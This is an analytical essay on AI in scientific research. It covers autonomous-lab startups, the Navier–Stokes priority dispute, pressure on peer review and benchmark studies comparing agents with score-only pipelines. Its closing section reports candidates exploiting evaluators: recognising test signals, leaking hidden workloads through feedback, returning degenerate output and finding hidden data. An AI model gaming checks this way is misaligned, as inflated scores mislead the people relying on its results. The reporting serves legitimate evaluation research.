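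The need for an evaluator limits the market for AlphaEvolve. A delivery company that can already calculate the cost of a route can start using it almost immediately, but a company that wants a less toxic drug can't, because no program reliably computes toxicity in people. Laboratory companies can sell such customers the missing measurement. In that respect, Warp's planned service is closer to a physical evaluator than to an autonomous scientist, and it could accept molecules from a person, a proposal tool or an agent.

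### What each system decides

Companies in both groups call their products agents, platforms or engines, so how decisions are divided is a better guide to what investors are paying for. Several entries in the table describe plans because the companies are still building these systems.

| Company or product | What the system decides | What people still decide | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic Labs | Which experiments to propose and run, and what to try next (planned) | The goal, starting with superconductors; whether to use the results | Autonomous laboratory |
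| Lila Sciences | Hypotheses, experimental designs and next steps | Which commercial problems to work on; clinical trials and industrial scale-up | Autonomous laboratory |
| Discovery Loop | Which computer experiments to propose and run, and how to change the code | The areas of research; which results to share or sell | Research agents, with an autonomous discovery agent as the aim |
| Warp Sciences | How robots make and test variants of a molecule (planned) | The starting molecule and the rest of the drug's development | Automated testing service |
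| Isomorphic Labs | Predicted properties and suggested designs | Which candidates to make and test; clinical trials | Proposal tool, with agents for some of the work |
| AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud | The next candidate program and which earlier ones to build on | The problem, the evaluator and whether to use the result | Score-only pipeline |

In every row, people choose the problem. This may reflect what current models can do, but it is also how these companies expect to earn money. Customers pay for answers to their own questions and would have little use for an agent that pursued different ones. The commercial pressure in these deals is mostly toward giving software control of the trials, and investors could profit from that even if no system ever set its own research agenda.

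On December 1, 2026, Amazon committed up to $100 million to Amazon Discovery Labs, which pairs its researchers with Lila's AI and robotic laboratories, according to Newsroom America. Together they will test coolants, fuels, packaging and quantum materials. Amazon chose areas where it would benefit from improvements, and Lila's system will look for them. The $100 million is the maximum for the whole program, so Lila could receive much less.

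Periodic's early commercial work gives its system even less freedom. The company is training agents to help engineers interpret experimental data at a semiconductor manufacturer whose chips have trouble getting rid of heat. The engineers remain in charge of the product, and the manufacturer is paying for better assistance for them. Revenue from such work could later fund a more autonomous laboratory.

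### Valuations, customers and doubts

Investors can accept a high valuation for a company they think will probably fail. For example, if an investor sees a 10% chance that a startup will be worth $100 billion and a 90% chance that it will be worth nothing, they could accept a valuation of up to $10 billion, ignoring the years of waiting. Gwern's prediction depends on autonomous systems being better or cheaper in use, which no share price can establish before the systems exist.

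Warp's valuation had to rest on investors' judgment of the founders, the market and the plan, not on performance. When it launched, the company had about 20 employees and, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Warp Sciences Raised $215 Million Before It Had a Product* (2026), no public product or disclosed customer. The same is probably true, to a lesser extent, of Discovery Loop's valuation. The company raised $1.2 billion within four months of its founding. Its team of 43 includes three holders of the ACM Prize in Computing, and an investor might back such people whatever they proposed to build.

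The companies' own evidence of progress is hard to compare. Dean reports that Discovery Loop has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops and that its staff are at least ten times as productive as any they have seen elsewhere, but he doesn't name the metrics. A count of loops measures activity, as OpenAI's agent-workdays do, and one loop might produce a new training method while another saves a second of computing. Discovery Loop has begun to share early results with a small group of companies. Whether they pay for more would be better evidence.

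Lila claims its platform has made thousands of discoveries in the life sciences, chemistry and materials, according to Fierce Biotech's 2025 article *Flagship's Lila Sciences lands $235M to expand AI-powered autonomous research labs*. Without a definition, a "discovery" could be anything from a new catalyst that a factory wants to use to a slightly better version of a known molecule. The number would mean more if customers paid to use the results or independent groups reproduced them.

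Isomorphic has the most established partners, including Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson. It has more than 20 drug programs under way and reports positive results from preclinical tests. In January 2026, Hassabis expected its first clinical trials by the end of the year. The $5 billion it raised in November more than doubled its total funding, though none of its drugs had entered a trial. Hassabis wouldn't give an updated date at the time, but said the company's regulatory submissions were on track.

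Pharmaceutical companies have a strong reason to keep paying for new approaches. Nangia (2025), in *Lila Sciences*, points out that their research productivity has stagnated overall, apart from successes such as COVID-19 vaccines and the newer obesity drugs. When existing methods bring poor returns, even an unproven alternative can be worth a large investment. This helps explain the investment in both agents and design tools, but it is not a reason to favour agents.

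Some observers think investors have spent too much. In September 2025, Axios wrote that the billions of dollars spent on AI drug discovery had begun to look like "fool's gold". It quoted the Financial Times, which had found few AI-discovered drugs in late-stage trials and none approved, even though more than ten years, the usual time to develop a drug, had passed. As of November 2026, regulators had still not approved an AI-designed drug.

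Von Maltzahn attributes this record to earlier companies using AI to search decades of existing research for overlooked discoveries. Lila would instead generate new knowledge in its own laboratories. If he is right, past failures are evidence against tools that depend on old data and a reason to fund laboratories. But most drugs that fail do so in people, and running thousands of tests on cells doesn't automatically make a laboratory better at predicting what happens in a patient.

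There are also doubts about how much labour the laboratories save. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, asks whether laboratories that run around the clock can be trusted to get their results right. The repairs in the title matter to investors too, because a robot that runs 24 hours a day but needs a trained person on call replaces some routine work but not one of the more expensive employees. The owner can still profit if that person looks after ten robots. If each robot needs its own person, the laboratory would have to justify its cost through better experiments rather than lower wages.

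## Competition for priority, publication and public research money

Academic researchers compete for credit, publications and grants more than for investors' money. All three give them reasons to use AI, but only some of those reasons favour agents over proposal tools or score-only pipelines.

### The Navier–Stokes race

Scientists usually credit a discovery to whoever announces it first, so a group that finishes a week late may get little recognition for years of work. In September 2026, mathematicians saw that a company with enough computing power could quickly enter such a race.

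The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions to reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or "blowup". The Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer. The problem's wording allows a mathematically smooth outside force to push the fluid.

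Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had found an unusual way to build blowups by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, by 2023 they had made it work for a version of the Euler equations, which leave out friction, but only with a force that wasn't smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic continued this work with several companies' language models. After a year of mostly slow progress, they had a proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force. By August 22 they had checked it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. The model's first draft was barely readable, so they began rewriting it.

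On September 1, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they responded by setting a new internal model to work on all the open ones. A group of about 10,000 agents had a Navier–Stokes solution after 88 hours, and another model took 17 more hours to formalize it in Lean. OpenAI announced the result on September 8, about 12 hours after Buckmaster and Alpöge had released theirs.

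OpenAI's staff steered this effort a good deal. They chose the problems and told some groups of agents to prove that the fluid stays smooth and others to prove that it can blow up. They also assigned easier problems. When nearly 100 agents solved the Euler equations with no outside force, staff moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to build on. Later, staff used Codex to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to the others. The agents chose their own methods for the problems they were given, ran code and exchanged 2.7 million messages.

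Buckmaster's account of what happened between the two groups is hostile to OpenAI. He says that in a meeting on September 6 an OpenAI employee asked him, "Why would you ruin your career?" Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* describes the remark as a stark warning. He and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex. By Buckmaster's account in Scientific American, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that the model had looked up user data but wouldn't say whether its training had included any. Buckmaster has also said he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his and Alpöge's work.

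Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Forkast. OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour prompted its effort and that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with a smooth force. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before it was released, that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem, and that the proofs differ significantly. OpenAI said in its announcement that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. Outsiders can't settle that question without OpenAI's training records.

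Even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, the case is discouraging for groups that work more slowly. Buckmaster and Alpöge released their proof 16 days after checking it. OpenAI found and checked its own in less than four and a half days, so a competitor that started from a rumour could have finished while the pair were still writing. Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that the pair had to release far earlier than planned, and Buckmaster apologised that one of their papers was "AI slop". Slower groups therefore have reason to tell colleagues less and to publish before their work is readable.

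Competing in the same way would also take a lot of money. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) across all the problems, which Willison calculates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounted for 130 billion of those tokens, or about $6.5 million. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the $1 million prize. In The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, had already argued in June that the laboratories use mathematics to attract investment. If he is right, a company can justify paying far more for a famous theorem than any mathematics department could.

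Buckmaster and Alpöge still had a version of the problem to solve. OpenAI had solved the Clay problem as written, but many experts think of the problem without an outside force, and Scientific American noted that OpenAI's method relied so heavily on the force that it might not extend to that case. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blowup with no force, also checked in Lean. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they used a different method, in which they computed an approximate solution and then proved that an exact one lies close to it. They also used AI heavily. Martínez-Zoroa, who had done his earlier work without AI, told Quanta Magazine that "it would have been nice to do this ourselves" and that he would have to adapt.

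Competition for priority clearly pushed mathematicians toward AI. It also favoured agents to some extent, because a company can put 10,000 agents on a problem overnight but can't hire 10,000 mathematicians. However, nobody spent $6.5 million on a score-only pipeline for the same problem. Such a pipeline would probably have struggled, because Lean simply rejects unfinished proofs and a search rule needs a way to tell promising failures from hopeless ones.

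### More papers than anyone can review

Most scientists' careers depend more on a steady output of papers than on work on a Millennium problem. In the 2026 Nature article *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues measured how that output relates to AI use. They analysed 41.3 million papers, which Physics World says date from 1980 to 2025 and cover biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a language model to identify the papers whose authors had used AI in the research.

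The researchers compared the model's labels with those of experts and got an F1-score of 0.875. This score combines precision P, the share of flagged papers that really used AI, with recall R, the share of AI papers that the model flagged:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If precision and recall were equal, about one in eight papers the model flagged would not be an AI paper, and the model would miss about one in eight AI papers. Errors of that size could make the comparison less clear but would hardly produce the reported differences.

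Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.85 times as many citations, and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. Dividing the citation ratio by the paper ratio suggests that they received about 1.6 times as many citations per paper. AI adoption was also associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics that scientists studied collectively and a 22% fall in their engagement with one another's work.

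These are correlations, and ambitious scientists with large teams may have been the first to adopt AI. But a young researcher who sees the figures has an obvious reason to use it, even if the field as a whole becomes narrower. The figures provide little evidence about agents, because nearly all of the papers date from before agents could do useful research. "AI" here mostly means tools, such as programs that classify images or predict the structure of proteins. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) likewise model AI as a tool that helps people search through many possible combinations, and expect it to raise scientific productivity without full automation.

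Agents have a more specific advantage when the product is a paper. A proposal tool or a score-only pipeline leaves a person to write up the result, whereas The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, also writes the paper. Its first version, released in August 2024, chose ideas in machine learning, ran the experiments on a computer and wrote papers for about $15 each.

In 2025 the company tested a second version by submitting three generated papers, with the organisers' permission, to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI but not which ones. One paper, which reported a negative result about a training method, received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, enough for acceptance. The company withdrew it before publication, as it had agreed.

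The AI Scientist's success at the workshop was limited. Sakana's team had picked the three papers it submitted from a larger number that the system generated. Workshops also accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference, and Sakana judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard. The accepted paper credited a well-known type of neural network to the wrong researchers. People wrote the 2026 Nature article about The AI Scientist, so it isn't evidence that the system can write for Nature.

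Cheap papers can still strain peer review if they are mediocre. At $15 each, a thousand would cost $15,000. If each paper needed three reviewers who spent three hours apiece, the reviews would take 9,000 hours, or more than four years of one person's full-time work. Most reviewers are unpaid volunteers, and journals can't easily recruit more of them to keep up with faster authors.

On October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal review, limited each submitter to two papers a month to conserve its moderators' time. It called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education. The total could still rise because the limit applies to each person,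 and most researchers had never submitted that often.

Under a limit of this kind, an agent that produces 20 papers a month is no more useful to a single submitter than one that produces two, unless somebody can tell which two are best. Tim Requarth, a neuroscientist and journalist, makes a broader version of this point in *AI won't fix a broken system*. He borrows another writer's comparison of AI in science to adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay.

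### What governments are paying for

Public funders could favour agents directly by making autonomy a condition of their grants, but so far most have funded AI more generally.

| Programme | Public money | Goal | Autonomy it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Genesis Mission | $320 million in initial investments (December 2025); a $293 million call for proposals (March 2026) | Double the productivity and impact of US research within ten years | Agents and robotic laboratories, on problems that officials choose |
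| UK AI for Science Strategy | Up to £137 million | Speed up research in fields such as materials, medicine and fusion | Some autonomous laboratories, alongside data, computing and training |
| ARIA's AI Scientist projects (UK) | About £6 million | Find out whether AI scientists can produce new findings | The whole cycle, from hypothesis to analysis |
| EU's RAISE pilot | €107 million | Give European scientists shared computing, data and expertise | None in particular |

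President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy runs it and is connecting its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models on one platform. The order calls for agents that test hypotheses and automate research workflows, and directs the department to review which robotic laboratories could run experiments directed by AI. The order provided no money, so the programme's scale depends on Congress and the department's existing budget.

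The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, asks for the most autonomy. It defines an AI scientist as a system that can develop hypotheses, design and run experiments to test them, and analyse the results. ARIA received 245 proposals and chose 12, including one from Lila Sciences. Each team got about £500,000 for nine months. A laboratory that uses Bayesian optimization to pick its experiments could fit the aims of the Genesis Mission or the wider UK strategy, but to meet ARIA's definition, its software would also have to develop the hypotheses.

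ARIA's programme is also by far the smallest in the table, and £500,000 would pay for only about a tenth of the Navier–Stokes search at public prices. The larger programmes mostly fund computers, data sets and robots, which a person with a proposal tool can use as well as an agent can. Public money is therefore a fairly weak source of pressure toward autonomy now, especially compared with the $1.2 billion that investors put into Discovery Loop alone. That could change if ARIA's teams do well, since a programme this small is partly meant to test whether a larger one would be worthwhile.

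### Responsibility and understanding

Journals generally refuse to list an AI system as an author because authors must answer for their work and an AI can't. Mathematicians stated the same principle in June 2026 in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. The declaration states that specific authors should take credit for results and responsibility for their correctness, and that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand an argument. Its signatories also want researchers to disclose the tools they use, as Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) explains.

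These rules require a person to vouch for the final result, but they let an agent work alone until then. A proof in Lean makes vouching for correctness much easier because anyone can run the checker, even if the public can't use the model that wrote the proof. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the intended theorem.

Many mathematicians object that a correct answer isn't the main purpose of their work. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Tao posted on his blog. They argue that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that companies which treat famous problems as benchmarks could destroy the conditions that produce new ideas. They also say that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate the new methods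 or credit earlier work. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

Tao (2026) had given an example five days before OpenAI's announcement. Engineers and forecasters already know what the fluid equations can do in practice, so a proof about blowup wouldn't change weather prediction much. The problem was valuable because working on it would lead to new mathematics. An AI solution that nobody learned from could end work on the problem without producing that mathematics. Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. He later wrote of the advertisement with mixed feelings, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*.

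Some mathematicians dispute the medallists' ranking of aims. Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, argues in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that some mathematicians mainly want to understand and others mainly want to solve problems, and that neither temperament is wrong. His group at Cambridge had been trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models then succeeded without those insights, and Gowers says the group has had to accept Sutton's bitter lesson. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that some human proofs are already more than any one person can absorb, and that a community can work through an AI's proof in the same way it works through those.

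If Nguyen is right, the community will need time to digest new proofs. In November, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. The proof for the Euler equations without a force was readable. The Navier–Stokes proof had a clear strategy but still needed a proper write-up, and a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis existed only as an enormous Lean file. Suppose that finding a proof takes a year and digesting it takes six months. Agents that find it in four days cut the total from 18 months to just over six, but agents twice as fast would save only two more days. Mathematicians who want to understand the result would then gain more from a tool that explains it well than from a faster agent.

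## Results when tools and agents pursue the same score

When a program can score every candidate, a score-only pipeline and an agent can work on the same problem with the same model and budget. The difference between their results then shows how much the agent's freedom helps. Several groups ran such comparisons in 2026, and the agents usually scored higher. Most of their advantage seems to come from running their own experiments before submitting a candidate. The evidence that agents should also direct the search is weaker, and the two most detailed studies have conflicting results on this point.

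### AgentDiscover and its rivals

The strongest results for agents come from Farahbakhsh and colleagues, who tested AgentDiscover on 24 problems in October 2026. Seven of the problems were past contests from AtCoder, a Japanese programming site, and the researchers compared four systems on five of those contests. Entrants in these contests compete to write the program with the best score on an optimization problem that nobody can solve perfectly in practice. Every system used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and had the same budget for it within each contest, between $120 and $200. AtCoder's official tests scored the programs. The table shows where each program would have ranked among the original entrants.

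| Contest | OpenEvolve | EvoX | CORAL | AgentDiscover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHC006 | 1st | 4th | 1st | 1st |
| AHC012 | 5th | 9th | 1st | 1st |
| AHC015 | 15th | 4th | 4th | 1st |
| AHC025 | 37th | 21st | 2nd | 1st |
| AHC041 | 10th | 31st | 1st | 1st |

OpenEvolve and EvoX are score-only pipelines, although EvoX revises its selection policy when progress stalls. In CORAL and AgentDiscover, coding agents direct the search. CORAL outscored both pipelines in all five contests, and AgentDiscover outscored CORAL in all five, by margins from 0.02% in AHC012 to 8% in AHC015. Rankings against human entrants deserve less weight than these comparisons between systems. AgentDiscover ranks between 1st and 5th if entries made after the contests closed are included. Opus 5 may also have learned from published solutions, which would have helped all four systems.

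In another task, the systems had to make a small program, or kernel, run as fast as possible on a simulated processor. AgentDiscover cut the program to 1,016 processor cycles with $25 of model use, and no other system got that low with $118. It finished at 960 cycles, compared with 1,098 for EvoX, 1,148 for CORAL, 1,156 for ShinkaEvolve (another score-only pipeline) and 1,174 for OpenEvolve. EvoX was ahead of CORAL at every spending level, so letting an agent direct the search does not guarantee a better result than a good preset procedure.

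On eleven mathematical and computer-systems tasks with the older Claude Opus 4.6, AgentDiscover had the best score on seven and tied for the best on four. Each system was limited to 100 candidates rather than to a set amount of spending, because CORAL's developers had published no spending figures for the rival results. This kind of limit favours agents, since it doesn't count the private trials they run between submissions.

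AgentDiscover differs from a score-only pipeline in at least two ways. Its agent decides what to build on and when to change the direction of the search, and it runs experiments while preparing each candidate. Farahbakhsh and colleagues credit both differences for its lead over the pipelines, but they did not test an agent that could experiment under a preset search rule. Their results therefore show that the combination works well, but not which part a laboratory needs.

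### What an agent's own experiments add

*AgenticEvolve* separates the two differences better. Its system runs three parallel searches, each controlled by an agent that remembers the whole search, can read any earlier program, and decides which one to build on. Between submissions, the agent can write and run scripts to investigate the problem. The researchers compared this system with OpenEvolve and with a version that was identical except that its agents couldn't write or run scripts. They used three inexpensive models and ran each system five times per task.

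One task was to pack items into bins as they arrived, and the other was to schedule jobs in a workshop. The agent couldn't see the evaluator's test cases, but it knew how the researchers had generated them and could make similar ones. The table gives average results on the hidden cases, where lower is better. Bin-packing figures show how far the number of bins used exceeded a theoretical minimum, as a percentage, and scheduling figures show average lateness relative to a published rule.

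| Task and model | OpenEvolve | Agent without experiments | Agent with experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, DeepSeek | 5.74 | 5.54 | 3.42 |
| Bin packing, GLM | 5.54 | 6.30 | 4.46 |
| Bin packing, Qwen | 6.13 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| Scheduling, DeepSeek | 0.911 | 0.970 | 0.840 |
| Scheduling, GLM | 0.931 | 0.928 | 0.847 |
| Scheduling, Qwen | 0.978 | 0.981 | 0.820 |

Without experiments, the agent did about as well as OpenEvolve, and none of the six differences between them was statistically significant. OpenEvolve could evaluate up to 180 candidates and the agent 90, but their results were also close when the researchers compared them after equal numbers of evaluations. So experiments helped a lot on these tasks, but memory and a free choice of starting point helped little by themselves.

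A bin-packing run illustrates how experiments help. The items had sizes from 20 to 100 and each bin held 150. The usual rule, Best Fit, puts an item in the bin where it leaves the least space. The agent generated 400 sequences of items and found that 58% of Best Fit's waste came from gaps smaller than 20, which no item could fill. It then estimated U(L), the space that a bin with L units free would eventually waste. Below 20, U(L) is simply L. At larger values of L it was between about 7 and 11. The agent's new rule placed an item of size s where this quantity was highest:

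U(L) − U(L − s)

Suppose an item of size 30 arrives when one bin has 45 units free and another has 90, and U is 9 for every gap above 20. Best Fit would put the item in the first bin and leave a useless gap of 15. The new rule scores the first bin 9 − 15 = −6 and the second 9 − 9 = 0, so it puts the item in the second. The agent tuned the rule on its own sequences, and its first submission cut the excess on the hidden cases from 6.55% to 5.39%. A generator in a score-only pipeline could have proposed the same formula, but it would have had to guess the values of U or submit a program that estimated them.

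The full system also cost several times as much per run as the version without experiments, though its average cost per run never exceeded about $4.50. At equal cost, it beat OpenEvolve with DeepSeek and Qwen and roughly matched it with GLM. The researchers didn't test whether the version without experiments could have caught up by spending the same money on more submissions.

The advantage was larger in equation discovery, where the agents could see the data. Out of twelve problems, the full system recovered the structure of eleven equations, the version without experiments recovered six, and LLM-SR, a score-only pipeline, recovered three. LLM-SR evaluated 12,000 candidates for $111, and the full system evaluated 316 for $6.54. Each system ran only once per problem.

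Experiments also helped the agents work around a weakness in the evaluator. In one problem about population growth, the evaluator's standard fitting routine settled on the wrong frequency for a repeating term. The agents scanned many frequencies, found the right one and wrote it into their equation within two submissions. The version without experiments took until its 107th submission to recover the equation, and LLM-SR took until its 209th sample. A person who noticed the fault could have added the same scan to the evaluator, which would have helped the pipeline too.

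*AgenticEvolve* describes two other results that support the same conclusion. Removing the data-analysis tool from SR-Scientist, a different equation-finding agent, cut its success rate from 63.6% to 35.7% with one model, and by less with two others. The second result comes from Vesper, which runs coding agents inside an evolutionary search where a preset rule chooses the starting candidates. With a fixed number of tokens, Vesper did better when it reasoned more about fewer candidates than when it generated more candidates.

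An agent that can only read seems to gain much less. Ai and colleagues replaced the single model call in three score-only pipelines with an agent that could read and search files before it wrote a candidate. OpenEvolve improved by 3% to 20% on three tasks. EvoX and AdaEvolve, which adjusts how widely it searches as scores come in, changed by −1.2% to +1.9%. So whether it helps to give an agent more autonomy in proposing candidates depends on what the agent can do with it and how good the surrounding search already is.

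### Who should govern the search

Ai and colleagues (November 2026) ran the most direct test of governing. In both versions, a coding agent using GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, wrote the candidates. It had 50 tasks per run and could not read the evaluator. In one version, an outside program chose the starting candidates, which lessons entered the shared notes, and when to change direction. In the other, the agent that wrote each candidate made these choices with access to the full history. Each version ran three times on two problems: placing 26 circles in a square and writing a filter that removes noise from a signal.

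| Average per run | Circle packing: program governs | Circle packing: agent governs | Signal processing: program governs | Signal processing: agent governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.634 | 2.625 | 0.760 | 0.639 |
| Tokens, in millions | 25.9 | 33.2 | 27.6 | 32.8 |
| Initial approaches developed further, out of 4 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Shared notes written | 4 | 35 | 16.3 | 44.7 |

The agent's searches narrowed early. In all six of its runs, the best final candidate descended from the initial approach that scored highest, which happened in none of the six runs controlled by the program. About 90% of the agent's notes came from attempts that had changed the score by less than 2%, so later agents had to read many lessons with little evidence behind them.

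The gap of 0.121 in signal processing is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because each version was run only three times. Even if every run of one version outscored every run of the other, a separation that complete, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in ten, since there are only 20 ways to divide six scores into two groups of three. The circle-packing gap is small compared with the variation between runs.

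Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that the correct answer on the signal-processing benchmark, the exact clean signal, scores only 0.727, because the formula rewards smoothness and the true signal oscillates. If Ai and colleagues used the same formula, as their task's name and components suggest, then 0.760 is higher than the correct answer would score. Some of the advantage of outside governing may therefore come from oversmoothing the signal.

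Results were similarly mixed when Ai and colleagues gave every system the number of tokens that their own system, EvoTrias, used in a 50-task run. On signal processing, AdaEvolve, which follows a preset procedure, scored 0.727, while CORAL, whose agents govern themselves, scored 0.678 with one agent and 0.689 with four. AdaEvolve also came within 0.006 of EvoTrias, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with three runs. However, AdaEvolve made 131 proposals, while EvoTrias made 50. Making more proposals is reasonable when each evaluation takes seconds, but not when each requires a laboratory experiment.

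Ai and colleagues also ran the systems with Opus 5, a stronger model, and CORAL's average signal-processing score was much higher. They gave CORAL the same running time as EvoTrias and the pipelines the same number of proposals as EvoTrias.

| Model | OpenEvolve | EvoX | AdaEvolve | CORAL, one agent | EvoTrias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.637 | 0.710 | 0.696 | 0.664 | 0.733 |
| Opus 5 | 0.693 | 0.786 | 0.798 | 0.825 | 0.831 |

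CORAL trailed EvoX by 0.046 with GLM-5.2 and led it by 0.039 with Opus 5. Its gap to EvoTrias shrank from 0.069 to 0.006 with the same change of model. This is roughly what one would expect from Sutton's Bitter Lesson, since a better model should need less help with the search. But the results come from a single task with a questionable score, and CORAL and EvoTrias differ in more than what governs the search.

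This dependence on the model probably explains part of the disagreement with Farahbakhsh and colleagues, who mostly used Opus models. The governing agents also had very different support. Ai and colleagues gave their agent the raw history and let it add unchecked notes, while AgentDiscover's agent has a searchable database and regular fresh starts. When Farahbakhsh and colleagues replayed eight sessions with plain files instead of the database, the agents needed 1.4 times as many model calls before their first submission.

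The designs are also more alike than their descriptions suggest. AgentDiscover usually has a second agent that reviews past sessions and advises the next one on how to search. In 15 paired trials, a newly advised agent beat the previous best score within two candidates 73% of the time, compared with 33% without advice. EvoTrias prompts an agent for new directions when its search stalls. Both systems keep the candidate-writing agent's history from growing indefinitely, and both use something outside that agent to redirect its search. They disagree mainly about whether the agent should choose its own starting points, and only Ai and colleagues tested anything close to that.

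Results on teams of agents conflict too. *CORAL* (2026) reports that one agent already beats preset evolutionary search, and that four agents find solutions that a single agent misses even when given four times the computing. Ai and colleagues found no such clear benefit on 30 algorithm-design problems with GLM-5.2. One CORAL agent averaged 56.9 points out of 100, hardly more than the three pipelines, which averaged 55.3 to 56.7. Four agents averaged 61.9, but on the mathematical tasks a team of four used 3.9 times as many tokens as one agent. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that, on a scheduling task in their own system, four agents finished sooner than one but produced no better results for the same money.

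### A library of 680,000 lines

Agents have their clearest advantage in work that a single model call can hardly start. Ai and colleagues had EvoTrias improve part of OR-Tools, a large optimization library, without telling it which functions to change. They tested each new version on 300 problems from an annual solver competition. On each problem, a version earned 1 point if its answer was better than the original solver's and 0 if it was worse. If the answers were equally good, the two solvers split the point according to speed, so an unchanged solver would average 0.5.

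After 50 attempts, EvoTrias reached a competition score of about 0.566, which the researchers report as a gain of 13.2%. In a separate search on 60 of the problems, it gained 16.9%. These percentages are gains in the competition score, not in the solver's speed. The researchers measured them on the same problems that guided the search, so part of the improvement may not carry over to new problems.

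The experiment doesn't quite prove that this result required an agent. The whole library is too large for a prompt, but EvoTrias was allowed to edit only four files, totaling 5,073 lines, which many current models could read at once. A person who had already picked out those files could have given them to a score-only pipeline, but nobody ran that comparison. The pipeline might still have failed, because changes in one function had to match others and the files depend on much more code elsewhere. The agent clearly saved the work of finding the relevant functions and preparing them for a model.

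Ai and colleagues compared EvoTrias with the same coding agent working alone for 50 rounds. The lone agent gained 4.6% on the full set and 2.2% on the smaller one. This seems to favour governing the agent from outside, but the lone agent had to continue from its latest working version even when an earlier one had scored higher. The comparison would have been fairer if it could have returned to its best version.

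### Seeing the evaluator and fooling it

A high score is useful only if it reflects the quality of the solution. Ai and colleagues measured how much seeing the evaluator's code distorts scores. They ran three systems on signal processing, first with the code hidden and then with it visible, and tested the final programs on the original five signals and on 20 new ones with different shapes and kinds of noise.

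| System | Original signals: code hidden | Original signals: code visible | New signals: code hidden | New signals: code visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | 0.664 | 0.793 | 0.639 | 0.705 |
| CORAL, four agents | 0.708 | 0.789 | 0.731 | 0.711 |
| EvoTrias | 0.733 | 0.803 | 0.741 | 0.721 |

On average, seeing the code raised the score by 0.093 on the original signals but by only 0.009 on the new ones. One program written with access to the code identified which of the five test signals it had received and applied a filter tuned to that signal. It scored 0.809 on the original signals and 0.688 on the new ones. Access did help the single CORAL agent on new signals, however, presumably because the agent could also learn from the code what the task rewarded. In circle packing, access changed scores by less than 1%, since the task is to find one particular arrangement and there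 are no new cases to test.

Agents can exploit an evaluator even when its code is hidden from them. Farahbakhsh and colleagues kept their evaluators out of the agent's reach and still had to repair several. In a load-balancing task, candidates had to plan for unseen workloads. Some printed the workloads during testing, the server returned the printout as feedback, and later candidates contained the answers. This raised the best score from a legitimate 0.153 to 0.201. Another task asked for a reordering of a table's rows that would let a language model reuse earlier work. One candidate discarded the table, returned a single row repeatedly, and scored 0.994, while the best legitimate result was 0.737.

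Score-only pipelines have similar weaknesses. Ai and colleagues found that AdaEvolve and EvoX normally include the evaluator's code in some prompts, and removed it for their main comparisons. During work on *AgenticEvolve*, a candidate from the version that couldn't run experiments used a file path from an error message to find supposedly hidden data. A pipeline keeps a high-scoring program in its database whether it is a good solution or exploits a flaw.

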